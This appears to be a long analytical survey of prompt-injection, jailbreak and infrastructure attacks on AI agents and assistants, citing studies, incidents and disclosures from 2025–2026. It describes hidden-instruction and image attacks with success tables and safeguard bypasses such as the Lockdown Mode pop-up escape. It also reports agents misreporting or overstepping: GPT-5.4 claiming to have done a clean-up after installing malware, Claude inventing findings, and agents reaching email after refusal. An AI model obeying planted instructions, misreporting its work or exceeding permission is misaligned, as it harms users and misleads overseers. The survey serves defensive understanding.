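The researchers placed altered pictures on two kinds of web page that they controlled, a software project page and a copy of a Chinese programming blog. They combined each of 15 attack goals, such as copying a private key, changing a settings file or stopping a service, with each page and each of four harmless tasks. This gave 120 cases per model, or 600 across the five small open models.

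| Model | Wrote the attacker's command | Command became an action | Attack achieved its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS wrote the attacker's command every time, but no attack on it achieved its goal, partly because it clicked in the wrong places. Other agents lost track of the active window, typed incomplete commands or returned to the user's task. Part of the drop in success from the first stage to the second also comes from the test method. The researchers checked the model's text on stored screenshots but checked the later stages in a live browser, where small differences in display can spoil the picture's effect.

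Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successful attacks, while attacks on the other four models succeeded about 11% of the time on average. But when an attack fails because the agent is clumsy, that is not a reliable defence, because developers are working to make agents less clumsy. In some of the successful attacks, the agent ran the attacker's command and then finished the user's task, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed the attack.

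The attacker again needed to know a lot. Liu and colleagues made each picture with the same model they later attacked, and each picture had to appear in a fixed place. In a separate test, a picture worked in 11 of 12 trials in its intended position and in none of 96 trials when they moved it. A different window size or a new banner on the page might therefore stop it. The tasks also appear to come from Linux, so the percentages don't apply directly to Windows.

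Neither study of altered pictures tested a commercial agent. Together they show a real danger for open models when an attacker can predict the exact model version and screen layout, but they give little reason to think the same pictures would work on Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude.

### Hidden text on a Windows 11 desktop

The evidence on commercial models comes from attacks that mostly use text. The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform, published by Chen and colleagues in May 2026, includes a complete Windows 11 desktop on which agents could type commands and use the graphical interface. In 100 tests, a user gave the agent an ordinary task, but a file or a tool's output contained hidden instructions. In another 140, the user was the attacker and disguised a harmful request, for example as routine maintenance.

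The goals included data theft, malware, spying and damage to the system. The researchers counted a theft only if the data reached a server outside the test computer.

In one case, the user asked for a daily clean-up of temporary files. Hidden instructions led GPT-5.4 to create a scheduled task that would instead download and run an outsider's program every night. The agent then reported that it had done what the user wanted. Microsoft had warned about this kind of malware installation in a different agent.

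The table shows the share of attacks that worked. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can run on various models.

| Agent software and model | Hidden instructions | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-5.2 | 13.0% | 44.6% |
| OpenAI Agents, gpt-oss-120b | 14.7% | 33.3% |
| Google's development kit, Gemini 3 Pro | 13.9% | 38.8% |
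| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 7.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 7.7% | 21.7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 9.6% | 31.7% |
| OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 | 5.6% | 27.5% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.6% | 33.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 2.1% | 14.2% |

Hidden instructions worked much less often on the Windows desktop than in the platform's tests as a whole, where they succeeded 17.7% to 55.7% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both resisted attacks better in OpenClaw than in their own companies' software, most clearly when the user was malicious. GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 each carried out 20% of the harmful requests that the user made openly.

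These attackers needed much less knowledge than the makers of the altered pictures. An automated attacker developed the hidden instructions against GPT-5.1, with up to ten attempts at each goal. The researchers then used the successful instructions unchanged on the other agents. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker could place text in a file on the user's desktop or in a tool's output. Getting a file onto somebody's computer may only take an email attachment, but altering a tool's output is usually harder.

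The low rates for hidden instructions probably understate what a persistent attacker could do, because nobody adapted the attacks to each target. In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, most attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. The two tests differ in many ways, but that result is a good reason not to treat 7.7% as the risk of everyday use.

Chen and colleagues also compared text with pictures containing visible instructions, such as fake dialog boxes. On GPT-5.2, pictures alone succeeded in one of 100 cases, text alone in 28, and both together in 35. They describe the 35 as the result of their main test, but elsewhere they report that result as 13.0%. One of the two figures must be wrong or come from a different set-up, so the exact success rate is uncertain, but the difference between text and pictures is large enough to be believable.

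Hidden instructions worked more often on Apple's macOS than on Windows, by an average of 16 percentage points, but this comparison is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate on Windows to User Account Control, which asks for confirmation before a program makes important changes to the system. Some attacks did not work because the agent failed to click through the confirmation window. On macOS, the researchers had let the agent use administrator powers without a password, so the comparison is partly between two settings that they chose. The average also seems to leave out two OpenClaw agents that resisted every hidden instruction on macOS.

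A confirmation window protects the user only if a person answers it. An agent that gets better at operating graphical interfaces will also get better at clicking "Yes", so Microsoft's decision to give agents a separate account without administrator rights looks like better protection.

None of the three studies tested Copilot Actions, the agent workspace or Execution Containers. The DecodingTrust results apply to the commercial models it tested, inside software the researchers configured, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. It is still unknown how often hidden instructions would succeed against Microsoft's own desktop agent.

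### Windows Recall

Recall, another AI feature in Windows 11, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the user can later search for something they have seen. The main risk is theft of the stored pictures, which may show private messages, bank details and documents that the user has since deleted. Hidden instructions are less of a threat because Recall does not click or type. After Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, security researchers found that the preview kept the text from these pictures in an unencrypted database, which malware running in the user's account could copy. Microsoft postponed the release, encrypted the store, required users to confirm their identity before opening it and made the feature optional. It released the new version in April 2025, only for Copilot+ PCs, a class of computers with special AI chips. Tom's Hardware was still calling Recall a security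 nightmare when it covered the new agents. Encryption and access controls directly address the risk to stored pictures, but they do not stop hidden instructions from reaching a desktop agent, which has to read material from strangers to work.

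## Flaws in other assistants, agent software and AI infrastructure

In 2026, researchers turned ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, against their users, as researchers have also done with Copilot. They also found serious flaws in the tools, login systems and hardware that AI products depend on. Some of these attacks did not involve fooling a model.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

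OpenAI offers an optional setting called Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT users who are more likely to be targets. The company announced it on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). At the same time, it introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features of ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and its coding agent, Codex. By June, people on free and paid personal plans and businesses that manage their own subscriptions could switch on Lockdown Mode.

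Lockdown Mode limits the requests that ChatGPT can send to other servers. It also restricts or switches off live web browsing, file downloads, Agent Mode and Deep Research, a feature that compiles long reports from the web. These restrictions target the last of Willison's three conditions for data theft, a way to send data out, and are not intended to make the model better at recognising hidden instructions. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* describes them as deterministic, meaning that the software disables the tools regardless of the model's output.

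The setting makes the assistant less useful, as OpenAI acknowledges. A lawyer working on a confidential merger might accept that, but most people probably wouldn't. An injection could still make ChatGPT give a false answer, because the setting is meant to prevent data theft.

Check Point, an Israeli security company, found a way to get data out of ChatGPT despite Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can display a working preview of a web page inside a conversation. The page may contain a stranger's code, so OpenAI ran previews in a sandbox that blocked access to the user's cookies and stored data and prompted the user before a page contacted an outside server. But the sandbox's rules for pop-up windows were too loose, and a page opened in a pop-up escaped both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*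 (2026).

An attacker could begin with a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a customised version of ChatGPT. In the desktop application, chat data could then leak without the user clicking anything. The attacker could also make the pop-up show a fake ChatGPT update that offered malware, although this form of the attack works only if the user is deceived.

Lockdown Mode seems to have worked as intended on the tools its designers had considered. The preview pop-up gave data another route out, as a Microsoft Teams service had in EchoLeak, and OpenAI had apparently overlooked it. A fixed rule works however an attack is worded, but only on the routes it covers.

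The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* refers to an "entire chat history", but Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, spoke more carefully of "silent chat data theft", which need not include everything a user has typed. OpenAI repaired the flaw on its own servers on 18 September 2026, and Check Point described it publicly seven weeks later, on 5 November.

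In late October Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the preview feature that could let an attacker take over the account of someone who opened a shared conversation and its preview. Check Point had earlier found that a single malicious prompt could make the environment where ChatGPT runs code send out a user's messages, uploaded files and summaries without any warning. OpenAI has fixed that flaw. In September Check Point Research reported a hidden channel through which data could pass between users' accounts.

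Check Point, which sells independent security layers for AI, concludes that AI needs such a layer. The pop-up strongly supports the company's narrower point that a weakness in the surrounding application can undo a protection built for the model.

### Grok and the limits of checking text once

In August 2026, Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa AI showed that Grok could leak a user's data when asked to summarise a web page, because it followed instructions hidden in the page. According to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026), the attacker's server received the user's name, rough location, subscription level and current chat. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, also reports the loss of chats and location data.

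The underlying cause is that the filter finishes its check before the instructions become readable. SC Media (2026), a security news site, explains that safety filters usually inspect incoming text as it stands, but a model can change the form of that text afterwards while doing what the user asked. Wei and colleagues warned of such gaps between a filter and its model in 2023.

A developer could check the text again after the model has changed it, or stop the assistant from contacting unfamiliar servers, instead of training the filter to recognise more disguises. Blocking unfamiliar servers does not depend on recognising the instructions. SC Media reports that the method used against Grok also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini, though it does not report stolen data in that case.

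Adversa reported a success rate of roughly 40% over about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Even 20% is high for a task as routine as summarising a page.

Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August, 77 days later. At that point there was no patch, CVE or public advisory. With no advisory to confirm a fix, the flaw may still be open.

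In November, Dent (2026) reported in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* that a flaw in another Grok product, the coding agent Grok Build, had leaked sensitive data from thousands of users, including the company that makes it. Later that month, Kahan (2026) described three studies of Grok's security and privacy for the Israeli news site ynet. The studies found a flaw that let an attacker take over servers, tens of thousands of apps that exposed sensitive information, and agents that tried to reach users' email and calendars after the users had refused. The two reports may partly overlap. Only the agents' persistence is clearly about how a model behaves, and the exposed apps and servers look more like conventional security failures.

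### AutoJack: from a web page to the computer itself

Letting an attacker start programs on someone's computer is worse than exposing a chat, because the attacker can then do nearly anything the computer's owner can. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an attack of this kind, called AutoJack, which its researchers had found in AutoGen Studio, the company's own open-source tool for building and trying out teams of AI agents.

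AutoGen Studio runs on the developer's computer. It includes a small background service that can start other programs for agents to use as tools. Only the developer should be able to send commands to this service.

The attack starts when one of the agents opens a web page that an attacker has prepared. Like most web pages, it contains a script, a small program that the browser runs as soon as the page opens. Because the browser is on the developer's computer, the script can contact the background service and have it start a program. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker needs no password and that nobody has to do anything once the page has loaded.

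This attack hardly depends on the model. A prompt injection can bring the agent to the page, but a planted link is enough, because browsing agents are built to open links. The script on the page then carries out the attack, so opening the page would expose the computer even if the model ignored every hidden instruction there.

AutoJack depended on three weaknesses, which Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches AutoGen Studio Bug Chain That Allowed Arbitrary Command Execution* sets out:

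| Weakness in the background service | Why it might seem minor | What the agent's browser changed |
|---|---|---|
| It trusted connections from the same computer | The developer normally controls the programs there | A stranger's script was now running there too |
| Some requests skipped the login check | Outsiders were not supposed to be able to connect | The script could connect without a password |
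| A request could specify which program to start | Developers may run what they like on their own machine | The attacker could make the choice |

Each weakness looks tolerable as long as something else keeps strangers out. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites*, calls all three minor, and a reviewer who assessed them one at a time could reasonably have done the same. Together they left no barrier between a web page and the developer's computer. The attack needed all three, so closing any one of them would probably have stopped it. SearchLeak, one of the attacks on Copilot, had a similar structure.

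Microsoft had demonstrated a fairly narrow risk, though that headline, with its agents "being 'AutoJack'-ed", could make readers think that attacks were under way. The risk affected only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from the project's code on GitHub during a short period before the repair. People who had installed the finished package were not exposed.

Programmers have long treated a connection from the same computer as a sign that the owner is behind it, and this assumption is much more common than the flaw it led to here. Browsers already made the assumption less safe, since people visit strange websites, but an agent may open hundreds of pages with nobody watching. Other tools that share a computer with a browsing agent may well have similar weaknesses.

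### How Hacktron entered OpenAI's systems

In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the small Indian security firm Hacktron AI, broke into OpenAI. They did not have to deceive ChatGPT, whereas AutoJack needed an agent to open a page. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws, and their work became public in September.

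The team started with OpenAI's user forum, which runs on Discourse, another company's software. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, traces the break-in to a flaw the team found on 25 July in how the forum handled uploaded images.

The researchers combined a weakness in OpenAI's customer forum with one in its single sign-on, a system that lets one login open several services. This got them from the forum to internal systems in under 72 hours, according to Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*. As with AutoJack, neither flaw alone would have taken them as far.

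They reached several employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through them, an internal code repository on GitHub. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that, to prove it, they used Codex to submit a pull request, a proposed code change that somebody normally has to approve before it takes effect. Access to staff accounts and source code is serious for any company, but the team is not reported to have copied the weights of OpenAI's models or read its customers' conversations, which would have gone much further. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems, and it paid a bounty of $6,500.

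The AI product made this conventional break-in worse. A few years ago, a stolen ChatGPT account would have exposed little more than old conversations. But the employees had connected these accounts to the company's software, so the accounts gave access to that as well. The more systems an assistant can access for its owner, the more a thief gains from the owner's login, even if the assistant is immune to prompt injection.

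Much of the press coverage was about the researchers' use of Claude, a rival company's model, as a hacking tool. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, took the case as a sign of how quickly AI is making sophisticated hacking easier. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, went further and told TechCrunch that anyone could do this with tools that cost $200 a month.

The team spent under $3,000 on AI, less than half of the bounty. That is still about 15 months of the subscription Fredrikson had in mind, and "anyone" is a stretch for three professionals who knew where to look and could judge what Claude gave them. Nobody has measured how long they would have needed without it. The case supports the claim that AI speeds up experts better than the claim that it turns beginners into experts. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) draws a better-supported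 conclusion, that even the leading AI companies are vulnerable.

### Altering a model in memory

All the attacks so far leave the model itself unchanged. A model's output depends on two things, which one can write as:

Output = f(context, weights)

Jailbreaks and injections change the model's context. While the model is running, its weights, or trained parameters, are held in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. An attacker who can change the weights there can change the model's answers even to ordinary questions.

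*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), published by CNN on 29 October 2026, reports on a demonstration by the hardware security company Eclypsium. Ho (2026), in the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, gives two examples. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights, and the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting medical help at once. Eclypsium said the attack took less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

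The usual safeguards are poorly suited to catching this. The patient's question contains nothing an input filter should block. An output filter for forbidden content might also pass the answer, since advice to rest at home is often correct. Safety training offers no independent protection, because its effects are stored in the same weights. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) mentions bypassed safeguards and misinformation as possible results.

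In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes earlier work in which researchers used this attack on an NVIDIA graphics card and reduced an AI model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%.

The way computers store numbers explains how a tiny fault can do so much damage. In one common 16-bit format, five of the bits hold an exponent, the power of two by which the rest of the number is multiplied. If the highest of those five bits flips from 0 to 1, the exponent rises by 16:

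0.02 × 2^16 ≈ 1,311

A weight that should have had a slight effect then dominates the others, and the error spreads through the later calculations. Eclypsium's examples are more worrying because the altered models still gave plausible answers, whereas an operator would soon notice a model that got nearly everything wrong.

The demonstration shows what could happen after someone has compromised the infrastructure, not how easily an outsider could do so. CNN's headline refers simply to AI hardware and doesn't mention that the infrastructure must already be compromised. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company carried out the demonstration on NVIDIA's platform, in partnership with NVIDIA. The researchers are not reported to have altered the answers that ChatGPT or Claude gives to the public. Eclypsium believes that other companies' hardware is open to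 similar attacks.

An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks this route. That may be right where the protection is on. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes how two other research teams used the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards to take full control of the host computer. Their attacks required a memory protection to be off, which was the default.

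Both companies have a commercial interest, since Eclypsium sells hardware protection and NVIDIA announced a new security platform at the same time. However, two independent hardware experts supported the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the National Security Agency and CISA. Eclypsium named governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, as possible attackers. They seem more realistic attackers than ordinary criminals, who can steal emails with much less effort.

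Users cannot inspect the weights behind a chatbot's answer. An operator could compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy, but an attacker who controls the machine running the comparison might be able to falsify the result.

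## Real attacks that used jailbreaks or hidden instructions

Most of the attacks described so far were researchers' demonstrations, and the Copilot flaws have no known victims. But spies and criminals have also used AI models against real targets. Nearly all the evidence comes from AI companies and security firms, and it is much stronger for some cases than for others.

### A password stealer written by a beginner

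In March 2025, Cato Networks' *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* reported that a researcher who had never written malware had got popular chatbots to produce an infostealer, a program that steals saved passwords. The researcher, Vitaly Simonovich, used a role-play jailbreak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers*, it worked on all four systems Simonovich tried: ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and two DeepSeek models.

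The demonstration showed that safety training could fail on a plainly criminal request, and that someone with no experience of writing malware could get working code. It does not support Cato Networks' broader claim that any individual, anywhere, could now attack companies with off-the-shelf tools. Simonovich was a professional threat researcher who knew what an infostealer has to do and could tell whether this one did it. The program ran in a test environment, against a copy of Chrome filled with fake passwords. A criminal would also have to get it onto a stranger's computer and past the antivirus software. Cato also did not compare the method with buying an infostealer from another criminal.

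Cato did not publish the complete code. That was responsible, but it makes the program's quality hard to judge. Microsoft and OpenAI acknowledged Cato's report but did not respond further, and DeepSeek never replied. Google, which makes Chrome, declined to look at the code.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. A person directed the operation throughout.

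Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, describes an operation in which people did far less of the work. The operation had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

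The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. This lie is hard for a model to detect because real testers ask for the same things. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, wrote programs to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It gives two examples of how the time was divided:

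| Task | Claude's time | Human operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In both examples, the operator's share of the total time is about 1% to 14%. But time is a poor measure of who mattered most, because people chose the targets, decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and approved what to take. They had also built the software that ran Claude.

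Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days the company closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, which other companies need in order to check their own systems. The report also names no victims. Anthropic treats the speed of the operation, several actions per second at its peak, as proof that the model was working autonomously. That speed rules out a person typing each request, but ordinary scripts are just as fast, so it doesn't show how many of the decisions were Claude's.

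Anthropic also has an interest in this account, because it argues in the same report that Claude's abilities make it crucial for defence. But parts of the account are unflattering to Claude, which makes it more believable that the operation happened roughly as described. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign also relied overwhelmingly on free security tools that anyone can download. Outsiders still cannot confirm the 80% to 90% figure.

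### Trim's hacking service

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes how a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim turned jailbroken Claude models into a product. Maor's employer, Cato, followed Trim's posts on a Russian-language crime forum. Trim first posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus to win its members' trust. On 21 June 2026, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a service that scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes.

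Claude Opus 4.8 handled the most serious findings, and GLM-5, a Chinese model, wrote the reports. The models ran alongside 14 conventional scanning tools. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the models added to what those tools find.

All of this rests on what Trim told other criminals. Trim was a newcomer with good reason to try to impress them, and they had good reason to be sceptical. Maor names no victims. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes the service as commercial, but Trim was giving the first 50 testers free access and still looking for partners to make money from it. The date of the first post is also uncertain. Maor gives 13 March and Mascellino gives 31 March. The later date fits Maor's own "nearly three months" better.

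Trim also claimed to have adapted a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5. Maor considers this a significant escalation, arguing that Fable's absolute prohibitions come mainly from its system prompt. That seems doubtful, since Fable also has safety training and separate classifiers, which keep working even if an attacker has read the prompt.

Trim's case is therefore good evidence that criminals share jailbreaks and try to build businesses on them, but weak evidence of harm. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a clearer example of a criminal using a jailbroken model. Another lone Russian speaker had been running a political Telegram channel for American readers, with about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025 the operator used a jailbroken Gemini to write posts for it, manage servers and help guess victims' passwords. The operation also included a cryptocurrency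 fraud.

### Operations disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Unlike the espionage report, it lists technical indicators for several of these operations, so other companies can check at least part of the account.

| Operators | Targets | What Claude did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
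| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Automated much of the work, from phishing to sorting stolen data | Stolen email, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for unknown software flaws, even while its operators were away | Student data and citizens' records |
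| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Many companies, including an airline | Nearly all the work in one large theft of login tokens | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, many of them political | Helped write the tools and ran teams of agents | Access to at least 14 of them |

Anthropic concludes that the attacks themselves are familiar and that AI has changed how much time and effort they take. Some breaches took only two or three hours. Although the methods were familiar, some of the flaws were new. The hacktivist got in through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the Chinese-speaking group found several new flaws in a security product.

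These case studies include little detail about how the operators got Claude to cooperate, so they are better evidence of misuse in general than of jailbreaks. People chose the targets in each case. During tests in 2026, models from several companies also attacked outside systems on their own. That is a different problem because no attacker was directing them.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

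Several surveys published in 2026 looked for prompt injections that were already online. One, by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, and a fourth researcher, Pellegrino, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive of the web called Common Crawl. They looked for nearly 4,000 known phrases, then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove articles and tutorials about prompt injection. This left 9,676 pages:

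9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

The paper calls the practice widespread, but it appeared on only eight pages in a million. Data from two internet-scanning services brought the total to about 15,400 instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

Most of these instructions had purposes other than theft. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote more than 80% of the instructions themselves. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions, where a stranger could attack the readers of a legitimate site.

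Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials on 13 models asked to summarise pages containing such instructions. Smaller models given the page as plain text obeyed most often, 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are much lower than those in some of the contests and benchmarks described earlier, most obviously because few of these website owners were skilled attackers competing for a prize.

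Google searched the same archive and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and requests that AI keep away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but they looked like experiments and seemed unlikely to work. The malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base.

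Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a real scam advertisement for "military" glasses that contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 describes injection as "actively weaponized", but says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad checker. Zscaler found two more live campaigns, a payment scam and a site imitating a cryptocurrency platform, and measured their effect on an agent it had built.

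Not all instructions to AI are hostile. Unit 42's article opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to obey them.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps. The surveys support the claim that the change is slow, but they could have missed the most serious attacks, because a search for known phrases misses attacks that are worded differently. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and surveys of public pages don't cover private email, where an attack like EchoLeak would arrive.

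### The Cline incident

The best-documented real prompt injection attack reached developers through Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its makers set up a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands, which Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes as equivalent to letting every GitHub user run them.

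The agent had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions of Cline. An attacker who controlled the agent could use this storage to steal the publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. After five weeks of unanswered messages, he made it public on 9 February in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), and Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

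Cline made a second mistake while replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one active. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that stolen credentials still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. A week later, somebody used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours.

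That version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the developers had not asked for. It contained no malware, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) took its headline from another blog, where the 4,000 figure refers to downloads. One machine can download a package more than once, and automated systems download packages too, so probably fewer people were affected.

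When Khan published, it was unclear whether the intruder had come in through the agent. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found better evidence in a public archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an account that no longer exists had submitted a bug report containing a prompt injection, apparently copied from a test Khan had left visible. The same account had recently probed another company's test project, which invited such attempts, so Bargury thinks its owner was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. The program the injection called for is gone, so the link between the bug report and the stolen token is unconfirmed. Still, the timing, the signs of tampering Khan saw a few days later and Cline's own description of the attack are consistent with the intruder having come in through the agent.

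Cline rated the incident's impact as low, while Bargury considered it as serious as such an incident can be. Both views are defensible. The damage was small because the intruder chose a harmless payload, but the same flaw had exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extension, which had about 5 million installations. A criminal could have sent malware to many of them before 9 February.

Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Every new version carries a cryptographic record of where it was built. These are ordinary software fixes that don't depend on a model getting better at spotting injections.

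In its September report, Anthropic describes an attack by a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously extorted hotel-booking companies. The criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then revealed its credentials, including keys for paid access to several companies' models. The criminal continued the attack at the vendor's expense and then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. The goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says that every attempt failed. Anthropic does not name the vendor, so outsiders cannot check this case as they can check Cline's.

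### How much jailbreaks help attackers

A jailbreak helps an attacker only as much as it improves on their next best option, which is sometimes to use the same model without a jailbreak. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere. Stricter refusals might have stopped this, but they would also have blocked honest programmers. Kurt Seifried of the Cloud Security Alliance argues in TechNewsWorld's *AI Chatbots Can Be Easy Prey for 'Zero-Knowledge' Hackers* that a model is too safe to be useful if it won't identify which chemicals are unsafe to mix in a bathroom.

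Attackers can also use open-weight models. Cato Networks' *2026 Cato CTRL Threat Report* (2026) found uncensored criminal chatbots running on xAI's Grok and on Mixtral, which is open-weight. According to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, the seller of a rival product claims to have trained its own models so that it doesn't depend on any AI company. Trim's guide recommended switching to other models when Claude refused and, as a last resort, renting a server for about $3 an hour to run a model with its refusals removed. Better defences on Claude would do little to stop attackers if such a model is good enough for the job.

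Still, attackers seem to think the leading models are worth some trouble. The criminal who robbed the AI vendor tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased Claude. Another group sold what it called cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model, which makes sense only if buyers want the real one. However, stolen access is also attractive because somebody else pays the bill and the activity appears under the victim's name.

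Nobody has published a comparison of similar attackers using a jailbroken leading model and the best open-weight model, which would settle the question. Anthropic measures "uplift" as the extra harm done with AI compared with no AI. By that measure, an attacker who could have done nearly as well with an open-weight model still counts as having gained a great deal from Claude.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. Anthropic caught the espionage group because it can monitor Claude accounts. Nobody can monitor a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home, so many such attacks could go unreported. For the same reason, a careful attacker might prefer a weaker model that nobody monitors.

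On this evidence, jailbreaks probably help most with long, complicated operations, where a more capable model saves the most labour. They matter much less for a simple password stealer, which a criminal could already buy. The advantage of jailbreaking should shrink as open-weight models improve.

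## Designing AI systems to withstand hidden instructions

OpenAI and Microsoft now advise developers to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what an attacker can do next, as Cline did after its incident. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software caps refunds.

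### Marking and detecting hostile text

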